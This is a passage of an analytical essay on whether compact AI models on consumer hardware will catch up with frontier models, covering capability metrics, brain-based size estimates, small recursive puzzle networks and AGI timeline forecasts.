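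Part of that ninefold gain comes from cheaper chips, which don't help someone who keeps the same 32 GB graphics card. That person benefits only when developers fit more ability into the same number of parameters. To keep pace with the frontier, the effective size of the model on the card would have to grow as fast as the frontier's. The paper assumes that training computation rises with the square of model size, so 14-fold growth in computation a year means 3.7-fold growth in size. The number of parameters needed for a given ability would therefore have to halve about every six months. The densing law's halving time of 3.5 months is short enough, but the 7 and 15 months derived from estimates of training efficiency are too long.

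The paper's own data are mixed. Among models priced at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens, the best came steadily closer to the best model at any price on the MMLU-Pro exam. When the researchers grouped open models by parameter count, the gap seemed constant or growing, though they call these data inconclusive. For models with 7 billion parameters, their theory doesn't predict a peak until about 2027.

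### Measures with and without a ceiling

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask which other measures behave like loss. They write a measure as a function $P(C)$ of effective training computation and assume that it changes smoothly and never falls as $C$ rises. They call it "meek" if the gap between a faster-growing and a slower-growing developer always disappears in the end:

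$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^tC_0) - P(a^tC_0)\right] = 0 \quad \text{for all } b > a > 1$$

A measure that fails this condition is "mighty".

Any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, is meek. Both developers climb towards the same ceiling, and the one that gets there first has nowhere further to go. An unbounded measure, which has no maximum, is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation:

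$$\lim_{C\to\infty}\frac{P(C)}{\log\log C} = 0$$

The proof also needs a technical condition that rules out erratic growth. Two logarithms are needed because the logarithm of $b^tC_0$ is $t\log b + \log C_0$, so after only one, the difference between the two developers still grows with $t$. After the second, the difference approaches a constant, which is about 0.66 for the growth rates in the first paper.

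Almost nothing useful grows as slowly as the double logarithm of computation, which rises only from 3.8 to 4.5 when computation increases from $10^{20}$ to $10^{40}$ operations. On most unbounded measures, the frontier therefore keeps its lead as long as its computation grows faster.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had already described both outcomes. As training gets cheaper, small developers gain abilities that only large ones had before, while large developers use the same savings to build better models. The leaders stay ahead unless performance on the task has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters.

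### An invented example

Suppose that a model's chance of completing a task is

$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{task length}/\text{horizon}}$$

where the horizon is the model's 50% time horizon. Give a frontier model a horizon of 16 hours and a compact model one hour, then quadruple both horizons twice. All of these numbers are invented.

| Horizons | Success on a 4-hour task | Gap in success | Gap in horizon |
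|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours and 1 hour | 80% and 20% | 60 points | 15 hours |
| 64 hours and 4 hours | 94% and 50% | 44 points | 60 hours |
| 256 hours and 16 hours | 98% and 80% | 18 points | 240 hours |

The frontier model's horizon is always 16 times as long as the compact model's, which puts it four doublings ahead. If both horizons double every six months, the compact model is always two years behind. Even so, somebody who only has four-hour tasks would see the compact model catching up, while somebody who wants to delegate the longest possible project would see it falling behind.

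Even the success rates show a widening gap when converted to failure rates. The compact model fails four times as often as the frontier model at the start and 13 times as often by the last row. Fogelson and colleagues make the same point about "nines" of reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99% and so on). By their estimate, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation. The number of nines has no ceiling, unlike the percentage correct, so a frontier developer can keep extending its lead in nines on a test where the scores have nearly converged.

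"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" also applies its argument to METR's time horizons. The frontier model and the meek model both start at GPT-4's level in March 2023. The frontier model's horizon doubles every seven months, and the meek model follows the same path at 55% of the speed. With the paper's published constants, the gap in success rate on four-hour tasks is widest around the start of 2028, at 85% against 38%, and shrinks to three percentage points by 2035. Over the same seven years, the frontier model's lead in time horizon grows from 27 hours to about 120,000 hours, or about 60 years of full-time work.

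METR didn't test any meek models, so that curve is entirely calculated. Fogelson and colleagues call the results stylised estimates, not forecasts, and a result as extreme as a 60-year task is a good reason to read them that way. A different doubling time would change the dates but not the pattern.

### Which measure suits which work

Coding can show convergence or a widening gap, depending on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues describe one engineer who has to check an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. The success rate she measures cannot exceed 100%, so she will eventually have little reason to pay for the largest model. A second engineer wants to hand over the longest task that an agent can finish with tolerable errors, and he will keep seeing a difference between large and small models.

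Research probably divides in a similar way. Performance at checking a calculation or rerunning a published analysis has a natural ceiling, but there is no obvious ceiling for making discoveries, where most of the credit goes to whoever is first.

Compact models are more likely to match frontier models at persuasion when no one is arguing the other side. The share of an audience that a system can win over can't exceed 100% and presumably levels off well below that, so a compact model without an opponent may eventually do about as well as a frontier model. In a lawsuit or an election, each side can use its own system, and a small advantage in skill may then decide the result.

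Direct competition is the clearest case. Game researchers often give each player a strength and assume that a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Suppose a person has a strength of 1, a compact model 99 and a frontier model 9,801. The compact model beats the person 99% of the time and the frontier model does so 99.99% of the time, so they are almost equal against people, but the frontier model wins 99% of its games against the compact model. Chess shows a similar pattern, since a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion but stronger programs still beat weaker ones. When only the winner gets paid, as with a government contract, a competitor with even a tiny lead takes the whole reward. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading as another example.

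Human ability stays roughly constant, so a forecast that a compact model will match people at most cognitive work has a fixed target. A growing gap in time horizons between compact and frontier models is therefore not evidence against that forecast, but it is evidence against a forecast that compact models will match the frontier models of their day.

### Opposite conclusions for policy

If the abilities that matter have a ceiling, many people will eventually have them. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips would then only delay a rival country, and that a developer's heavy spending would buy only a temporary lead. Lynch made a similar point to MIT Sloan: "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long." Gundlach and colleagues argue that rules based on training computation may not be enough. The 30-billion-parameter model, at $2.7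 \times 10^{24}$ operations, would fall below both thresholds they cite, $10^{25}$ in the EU and $10^{26}$ in the US. They suggest regulating data, algorithms and research breakthroughs instead, and developing safety procedures during the "governance window", while only a few large organisations have the strongest models.

If those abilities have no ceiling, restricting a rival's access to chips can keep it behind for as long as the restrictions hold, and regulators can focus on a few companies. But those companies or their governments could become entrenched and dictate terms to everyone else. In a slide presentation that shares the paper's title, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Thompson adds that protecting models from theft becomes crucial in this case. If small models have advanced abilities too, he expects both developing countries and cybercriminals to have better tools.

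Fogelson and colleagues expect both convergence and widening gaps, even among dangerous abilities. Guiding a novice through a key step in making a biological weapon is a fixed threshold, and once a model has crossed it, further improvement may add little danger. Many small developers could eventually reach that point. The number of targets a hacking system can attack at once has no such limit, so the largest developers may stay ahead. Safety would also depend on how much defenders' systems had improved by then.

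### How safe the assumptions are

The first table assumes that frontier spending grows 3.57-fold a year, which would bring it to roughly the annual output of the world economy by year 20. Growth has to slow long before then. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that five technology companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, 2.2 times as much as a year earlier. That spending covers much more than training, but its slower growth suggests that training budgets can't grow 3.57-fold a year for long. In a November survey that PYMNTS cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months. For now the companies are keeping to their 2026 spending plans, which total about $750 billion according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750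 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

Gundlach and colleagues modeled a halt in the growth of frontier spending after five years. The gap in loss hardly changed, because the extra spending was already doing little to reduce loss. Slower growth in spending also wouldn't necessarily stop gaps from widening on unbounded measures. In the invented example, both horizons grew at the same rate, and the gap in hours still quadrupled each time.

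A more doubtful assumption is that developers keep training models to predict the same kind of human text. Only a limited number of skills help with that, so models gradually run out of things to learn. In reinforcement learning, developers can keep setting harder tasks, including ones no person can do. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their result holds there. They also warn that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. Arithmetic makes up so little of ordinary text that a model that is very bad at it could have almost the same average loss as one that has mastered it.

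Developers also don't all benefit equally from better algorithms. In a separate study of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the gain for the smallest training runs was as low as 20-fold over 11 years, or about 1.3-fold a year. If the meek developer gained 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, the gap in loss after ten years would be 0.32 instead of 0.09. This is an extreme case, because $1,000 pays for a much larger run than the smallest ones in that study. Frontier developers may also keep their best methods secret, which would slow everyone else down.

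Finally, the ninefold yearly gain for users with a fixed budget includes gains from distillation, which requires access to a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computation a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, US security agencies made similar accusations in September, and China called them unfounded.

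That access is getting harder to obtain. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim in October that new safeguards had reduced how much of Claude's reasoning distillers can extract by 90% to 99%. No outsider seems to have checked the figure, and even if it is right, distillers could still extract enough to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek R1. A cut of 90% to 99% would leave MiniMax with 1 to 10 billion.

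If outsiders were blocked from distilling frontier models, Google and OpenAI could still distill their own into small ones. The progress of compact models would then depend more on whether such companies keep publishing their small models.

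## Estimating how small a generally capable system could be

A compact model can become generally capable without copying a larger one only if general ability fits into a small amount of hardware. The human brain is the only known system with general ability, so most estimates start from it. Some very small networks can solve hard puzzles, which provides another kind of evidence.

### How much computation the brain does

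Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain. He consulted more than 30 experts for the foundation Open Philanthropy and considered four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates how much arithmetic it would take to reproduce the brain's signalling in enough detail.
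- The functional method takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain.
- The limit method derives a ceiling from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit.
- The communication method starts from how much information the parts of the brain exchange. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

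Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average. The total is $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals per second. If reproducing a signal takes 1 to 100 operations, reproducing them all takes $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ is necessary.

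These are estimates of what would be enough, and the true minimum could be much lower. They also assume the right software and plenty of memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation whose creator lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synapse strengths, so the program had to regenerate them at every time step.

The RTX 4090, a 24 GB gaming card, performs about $8.3 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second. If doing the brain's work takes $10^{15}$ operations per second, the card could do it at a twelfth of human speed, which might still be useful. Too little memory would be a bigger problem, because the system might not run at all.

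### Byrnes's case for one graphics card

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks a gaming computer could probably run a generally capable AI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that a computer with one RTX 4090 could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a top gaming computer of 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both figures assume that people already know how to build such an AI and have had about three years to make it more efficient.

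To estimate the computation needed, Byrnes adapts Carlsmith's mechanistic method. He assumes $10^{14}$ synapses and one operation per signal, which gives at most $10^{14}$ operations per second. He thinks the real requirement is far lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because programmers who understood the brain's methods could use them directly without simulating nerve cells. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes admits he has no justification for the factor of 100.

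When he wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on Metaculus was $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second, about 3,000 times his ceiling, even though those forecasts were for an AI that had to meet a much lower standard.

His memory estimate starts from language models. He guesses that GPT-3 would take up 100 GB after compression and holds about 100 times as much general and linguistic knowledge as a person, so a person's share would take up about 1 GB. He also guesses that this knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB. Storing 100 bits every second for 25 years also comes to about 10 GB.

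In 2024 Byrnes raised this ceiling to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The books might take up only about 3 GB, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress.

| Assumption | Memory | Smallest device that could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2023 | up to 10 GB | a 16 GB laptop, barely |
| Byrnes, 2024 | up to 100 GB | a 128 GB laptop |
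| One byte per synapse | about 100,000 GB | a data centre |

Byrnes left his probabilities unchanged, although 100 GB would not fit on the card he names. He might still be right, since 100 GB is a ceiling and he thinks most of a person's memories are inactive at any moment, so a program could perhaps keep those on a disk. But the correction shows how uncertain the estimate is. At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, the lower of the two estimates for language models, storing 10 GB would take 40 billion parameters, which is the limit for a compact model, and storing 100 GB would take 400 billion.

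### Why the synapse count seems to rule this out

If each synapse corresponded to one parameter, a brain-sized model would have 100 trillion parameters, 2,500 times the limit for a compact model. Byrnes's original estimate allows only about 0.001 bits per synapse.

Byrnes answers that synapses calculate as well as store information. A computer can fetch one number and use it in a thousand calculations, but the brain may need a thousand synapses to do the same. For example, each patch of the visual cortex handles a small part of the field of view and probably has to learn to detect edges separately, while an image-recognition program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. The visual cortex is only 18% of the neocortex, though, and Byrnes has no equally neat explanation for the rest.

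One commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepts that the brain may store fairly little information but thinks an efficient circuit would still be large. The commenter estimates that a brain-like network would have to read about $10^{14}$ bytes from memory every second. One RTX 4090 can read only $10^{12}$, so the network would need 100 cards. Byrnes replies that the system doesn't have to copy the brain's circuit. If everything it knows fits in 10 GB, one card can read all of it 100 times a second.

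Another commenter objects that Byrnes's comparison with GPT-3 assumes what he needs to prove, that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language ability requires. The commenter also suspects that spare capacity matters for learning, which Byrnes partly accepted in 2024. He now thinks a learner must track a huge number of guesses, nearly all wrong, until it has enough evidence to discard the wrong ones. That would explain why developers get better results from training a large model and then compressing it than from training a small one.

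He expects the extra capacity to matter little once the system has learned, so his estimate for running it stays about the same. But if he is right about learning, the direct route becomes harder, because a system that can run on one card might need much more memory while it learns.

### An algorithm nobody has

Byrnes's argument depends on a learning algorithm that nobody has found. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models will never be able to found and run a large company without human help. He expects a different kind of AI, closer to the brain, to manage this with far less computation. He argues that the underlying algorithm can't be extremely complicated, because the cortex has a fairly uniform structure and the instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome. But nobody knows how the cortex works, and the many theories about its layers contradict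 one another.

He even expects one consumer card to be enough for training. At his ceiling of $10^{14}$ operations per second, a person's brain performs about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations in its first 20 years. Training the 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes about 40 times as many. If his ceiling is right, people learn with less computation than that, but this doesn't give developers a method for doing the same.

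A commenter on the essay replies that early versions of a new algorithm will be inefficient. The commenter expects somebody to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, well over a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. In that case, the first generally capable system would be large, even if Byrnes is right about the algorithm. Byrnes thinks a start-up or university group could get there first, since people run many more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones. His 75% estimate doesn't depend on the first system being small, because it allows three years for shrinking the system.

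### Solving puzzles by running a small network many times

Some narrow skills require very little memory. Byrnes estimates that a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play chess better than any person. Two research teams have since got surprisingly good results on harder-looking puzzles with even smaller networks, mainly by repeatedly reusing the same parameters.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 27-million-parameter model, HRM, with two parts. The low-level part updates its internal state several times while the high-level part's state stays fixed. The high-level part then uses the result to update its own state once, and the low-level part starts again from there. HRM does this without writing out any reasoning in words.

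Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two parts with one network of only two layers, the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM. It has 7 million parameters, or 5 million in the version for Sudoku. The network works on three sets of numbers: the puzzle $x$, the current answer $y$ and a scratchpad $z$. The Sudoku version works as follows:

1. Start with a standard first answer $y$ and scratchpad $z$.
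2. Run the network on $x$, $y$ and $z$ to get a new $z$. Do this six times.
3. Run the same network on $y$ and $z$ to get a new $y$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice more. This completes one improvement step.
5. Carry out up to 16 improvement steps, each starting from the latest $y$ and $z$, then convert $y$ into the final answer.

Each improvement step uses the network 3 × (6 + 1) = 21 times. The network has two layers, so over 16 steps the data passes through 21 × 2 × 16 = 672 layers, but the computer stores only those two.

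During training, the program compares $y$ with the correct answer after every improvement step and adjusts the parameters, so the network learns to improve an answer that is still wrong. Researchers call this training method deep supervision.

| Test | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5% | 8% |
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55% | 87% |
| Maze-Hard | 75% | 85% |

Both networks learned from about 1,000 examples per type of puzzle, without first training on text. For ARC, Wang and colleagues made extra examples by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. The training data included the solved examples from each test puzzle, but not the test answers. The model also learned a separate label for every puzzle. During the test, HRM answered 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, reversed the alterations and submitted its two most common answers.

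Wang and colleagues compared their 40% with 34.5% for o3-mini, a much larger reasoning model from OpenAI. But o3-mini's score came from ARC's semi-private puzzles, which the organisers keep hidden, and HRM's came from a public set. *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis* reports that HRM scored 32% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those of ARC-AGI-2, so it was slightly behind o3-mini on the first test. The 2% means very little, since *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores below 5% as probable noise. TRM's 8% is above that level. Both results are still remarkable for networks this small, but large models have improved much since early 2025.

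### What produced the gains

Wang and colleagues compare their two-part design with the mouse brain but acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* found that the design hardly mattered, since an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well in the same training set-up. As Jolicoeur-Martineau reports the figures, the two-part recursion raised the score only from 35.7% to 39%, while deep supervision raised it from 19% to 39%.

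Recursion within each improvement step matters more for TRM, at least on Sudoku. When Jolicoeur-Martineau cut the number of times TRM uses its network per step from 21 to six, accuracy fell from 87% to 74%. The training method had an even larger effect. HRM's training adjusts the parameters using only the end of each calculation, whereas TRM's uses a full round of steps 2 and 3. TRM scored only 56.5% on Sudoku when trained with HRM's method.

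A four-layer version of TRM, with twice the parameters and about the same total depth, scored 79.5%, which was worse than the two-layer version. With only 1,000 training examples, a larger network can fit them too closely and then fail on new puzzles. Using a small network therefore partly compensates for having little data, and the result is not evidence that a language model with trillions of training tokens should be tiny.

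ARC Prize also found that training on other puzzles helped HRM only a little. Most of its performance came from training on the solved examples included with the test puzzles.

### Why a puzzle solver isn't a general model

Unlike a person or a chatbot, HRM has to be trained on a new ARC puzzle's examples before it can attempt the puzzle. The Sudoku and maze versions are separate networks, and none of the three can read a sentence. They would score close to zero on nearly all of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*.

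A high ARC score need not mean general ability, and the smallest puzzle solver is the clearest example. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that CompressARC, with only 76,000 parameters, scored 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1, but this is not good evidence that a generally capable system could be that small.

At 16 bits per parameter, a 32 GB card could hold more than 2,000 networks the size of TRM, each trained for a different task. But training each network would require examples with known answers, which most work doesn't provide. The collection also couldn't learn a new task by itself.

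*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that these networks also take more computation to run than their size suggests. If HRM's two parts have about 13.5 million parameters each, one attempt at a 900-cell grid uses 13.5 million × 96 network runs × 900 cells, or about $1.2 \times 10^{12}$ multiplications. Running 1,000 altered versions takes as many multiplications as a 30-billion-parameter model needs to write nearly 40,000 tokens.

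### From puzzles to language

Some researchers have tried to avoid retraining for every puzzle. *BDH-CQ* (2026) combines recursion with in-context learning, in which a model works out a new task from examples in its input. It too concentrates on ARC puzzles, so it doesn't show that the method works for language.

Looped language models do apply recursion to text, but they are much larger than HRM. Inkling 2 Mini stores almost 1,000 times as many parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter Nanbeige4.2 stores over 100 times as many. Their developers weren't trying to make them as small as possible, so neither model's size is a minimum.

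But language needs more storage than puzzles. At 2 bits per parameter and 100 bits per fact, TRM's 7 million parameters could hold at most 140,000 facts, and that would leave no room for vocabulary, grammar or reasoning. Even Karpathy's cognitive core, which would look up most facts, would have about a billion parameters.

### What is possible and what developers can build

The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible in a small object that uses about 20 watts, but not that developers can produce the same ability by training a language model of any particular size. Current training methods rely on huge amounts of text for breadth, or on tasks whose answers a program can check. Nobody has yet used them to make a compact model that learns unfamiliar work the way people do.

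The formula for capability density doesn't give a minimum size, and brain-based estimates are most useful for judging claims about that minimum. If Byrnes's memory range is right and an AI could store knowledge at 2 bits per parameter, 40 to 400 billion parameters should be enough for everything a person knows. A system that looks up most facts might need far fewer. We can't tell from the brain how many fewer, because it is only one working design and may be inefficient.

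Such estimates are little help in predicting when a small general AI will be built. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got a general AI to run on a home computer from 1995, but he thinks getting close to that might take a hundred years or a thousand. Byrnes's own 75% estimate is for a card already on sale in January 2023. If he is right, suitable hardware has been in shops for years, and the date depends on when someone discovers the algorithm.

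In June 2025 he guessed that this would "probably" take 5 to 25 years, or between 2030 and 2050. He based the range on his impression of current research and how quickly the field has moved. A more accurate count of the brain's operations would hardly change the range. A small recursive network that learned many new kinds of task from a few written examples, without retraining, would be a much better reason to expect an early date.

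## Weighing the short and the longer forecasts

Hardly anyone has published a date for a generally capable compact model. Byrnes's range of 2030 to 2050 is for the discovery of a new algorithm. Karpathy's date of about 2045 is for a billion-parameter model that can hold a productive conversation, and Osman and Pateder predict only when small models will match particular large ones. IBM Research's *The future of AI is in your hands* reports that a Stanford team expects the efficiency of local models to double or triple each year. The team's measurements in *Intelligence per Watt* work out at about 2.3-fold a year, so the team expects the recent trend to continue, but it gives no date for any ability.

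Forecasting platforms have a few questions that limit the model's size or the device it runs on. The most ambitious is *Is scale unnecessary for intelligence?* on Manifold, where people bet play money. It resolves Yes if, before 2030, a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters scores above 75% on GPQA (graduate-level science), 80% on SWE-bench Verified (programming) and 95% on MATH. The model may use tools and a fixed database, but not the internet or another AI, and it gets at most one minute per question. In February 2026, traders put the chance at 72%.

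These criteria no longer work well. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that at least 82 of its 500 problems have tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed all 82 would have to solve 96% of the rest to reach 80%, so the threshold favours models that have seen the answers, which the question's rules are meant to exclude. The question also sets a time limit but no hardware limit. In one minute, a model can write about 17,000 tokens on a fast hosted service running at 280 tokens per second, but only 3,000 on a laptop running at 50.

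Manifold's *What year will an o3-mini level model first run on a phone?* requires scores comparable to those of OpenAI's o3-mini on most benchmarks. A clarification sets a minimum speed of two tokens per second, at which 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take almost three hours. Manifold's *Can model 90% as good as o4-mini be created with open source* had odds of 18%. It allows almost 40 billion active parameters, so models that store hundreds of billions of parameters can qualify. Manifold's *Size of smallest open-source LLM marching GPT 3.5's performance in 2025?* measures size in gigabytes of memory and accepts quantised models, which suits home hardware better.

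Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) asked whether a model as good as the original GPT-4 would be downloadable before 2025. It resolved Yes in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release, but the question didn't limit the model's size. None of these questions is about general capability.

### Adding a lag to a frontier date

Without direct forecasts, the usual approach is to add two estimates:

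$$\text{compact date} = \text{frontier date} + \text{lag}$$

Both must refer to the same test and the same score. The lag can't be negative, because a compact model that reached that score first would itself be the frontier model. A forecaster who expects this should set the lag to zero.

The best-known early dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If compact models trail the leading ones by 6 to 12 months, a compact automated coder would arrive between the end of 2028 and mid-2029. Automating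 coding isn't the same as general capability, since a system could write all of a company's software and still be unable to handle its legal disputes.

The group has since moved its dates much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, a milestone much closer to general capability. If that happens around the end of 2027, the same lag would put a compact version in the second half of 2028.

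Both November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Anyone who thinks one is possible has reason to expect somewhat later dates than the group does.

On the longer side, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050, but only on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying by 80% removes the condition:

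| Year | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Chance without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Without the condition, the chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 2047 under the same condition.

Karpathy's forecast falls in between. In October 2025, he thought useful AI agents were about a decade away, or around 2035. FutureSearch (2025), which helped produce the timeline for *AI 2027*, quotes his description of the bottleneck: "Actually making it work." Its forecasters had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as their co-authors did. Karpathy may no longer think useful agents will take a decade. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, quotes him comparing the new coding agents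 of December 2025 to a magnitude 9 earthquake for his profession, but the quotation gives no new date.

| Forecast | Frontier date | With a 6–12 month lag | With a 12–24 month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | mid-2028 | end of 2028 to mid-2029 | mid-2029 to mid-2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | 2027 | mid-2027 to end of 2028 | 2028 to 2029 |
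| All white-collar work (Lifland and colleagues) | around the end of 2027 | mid-2028 to end of 2028 | end of 2028 to end of 2029 |
| Useful agents (Karpathy, October 2025) | about 2035 | 2035 to 2036 | 2036 to 2037 |
| AGI (expert panel, if before 2100) | 2050 | 2050 to 2051 | 2051 to 2052 |

The 6-to-12-month lag comes from Epoch AI's measurements in 2025, and the 12-to-24-month lag is a guess for private tests. Nobody has measured a lag for any of the milestones in the table or for Metaculus' two AGI questions, though anyone can put the questions' median dates into the formula. The criteria for those questions include a video game and a model car, so a lag measured on exams may not apply.

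### Uncertainty about the frontier matters most

The middle half of the expert panel's distribution runs from 2039 to 2065. Those 26 years are at least 26 times as long as the measured lag. If the two parts of the sum are independent, their standard deviations combine as

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{frontier}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{lag}}^2}$$

A forecaster who is uncertain by five years about the frontier date and by one year about the lag has a total uncertainty of 5.1 years. Learning the exact lag would reduce that by only about five weeks. For someone who is confident that the frontier date is in 2027, give or take six months, the lag is the larger source of uncertainty.

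Forecast dates for frontier AI also change a great deal. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, though not all of these dates were for quite the same milestone. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Quickly, There’s No Time* quotes Eli Lifland as saying that his median for a superhuman AI researcher has moved from about 2030 to 2027. That three-year change followed a single new report and is three to six times the lag.

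### When the lag itself would change

The lag may change if progress at the frontier speeds up. Suppose compact models are nine months behind when the frontier's pace doubles, and the frontier reaches general capability a year later. In that year, the frontier makes two years of progress at the old pace. Compact models started nine months further back, so at the old pace they need 33 months and arrive 21 months after the frontier. If their pace also doubles, they need 16.5 months and arrive four and a half months after it.

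The first case is plausible if companies keep better methods secret. The second is plausible if those methods spread quickly, or if AI researchers can work on small models too. A deliberate pause at the frontier would tend to shorten the lag, since compact models could catch up during it.

The lag is longer for smaller devices. Shrinking a model from 40 billion parameters to 4 billion, for a phone, takes 3.3 halvings. That adds 12 months if the size needed for a given ability halves every 3.5 months, 23 months if it halves every seven, and just over four years if it halves every 15 months. Tunguz estimates that people can run the equivalent of a new frontier model on a laptop after three to four months and on a phone after 23, a difference of about 19 months.

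His estimate is weak evidence because it depends on one short coding test. He also claims that the number of parameters needed to match GPT-4o fell 450-fold in 23 months. If the phone model has about 4 billion parameters, that implies GPT-4o had 1.8 trillion, which is the usual estimate for the older GPT-4. Erdil estimates that GPT-4o has 200 billion, which would make the reduction about 50-fold.

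### The same milestone, decades apart

Different definitions of AGI don't explain most of this disagreement. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures group forecast when an AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all white-collar tasks. The expert panel's standard, beating top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, isn't clearly easier or harder. Yet the AI Futures group gives a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the panel gives about 20% by 2039.

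The panel's date could be later partly because most panellists have to agree that AGI exists, and convincing them might take a few years. This delay could hardly explain a gap of two decades, though.

The panel also answered earlier, in April and May 2026, six months before the report that changed Lifland's mind. Its short-term forecasts already looked slow. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

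A commenter on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also argues that the baseline scenario in one of the panel's survey questions assumed faster progress than the panellists would have predicted unprompted, which would make the panel look more optimistic about AI progress than it is. The panellists only had to give a year for the AGI question, so the criticism doesn't directly affect the 2050 date.

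It makes more sense to average the two groups' probabilities than their medians, because averaging the medians would give a date around 2039, which neither group considers especially likely. A reader who trusts both groups equally would give the frontier at least an 18% to 33% chance of reaching this level before 2028, plus half of whatever small chance the panel would give.

### Evidence about the frontier date

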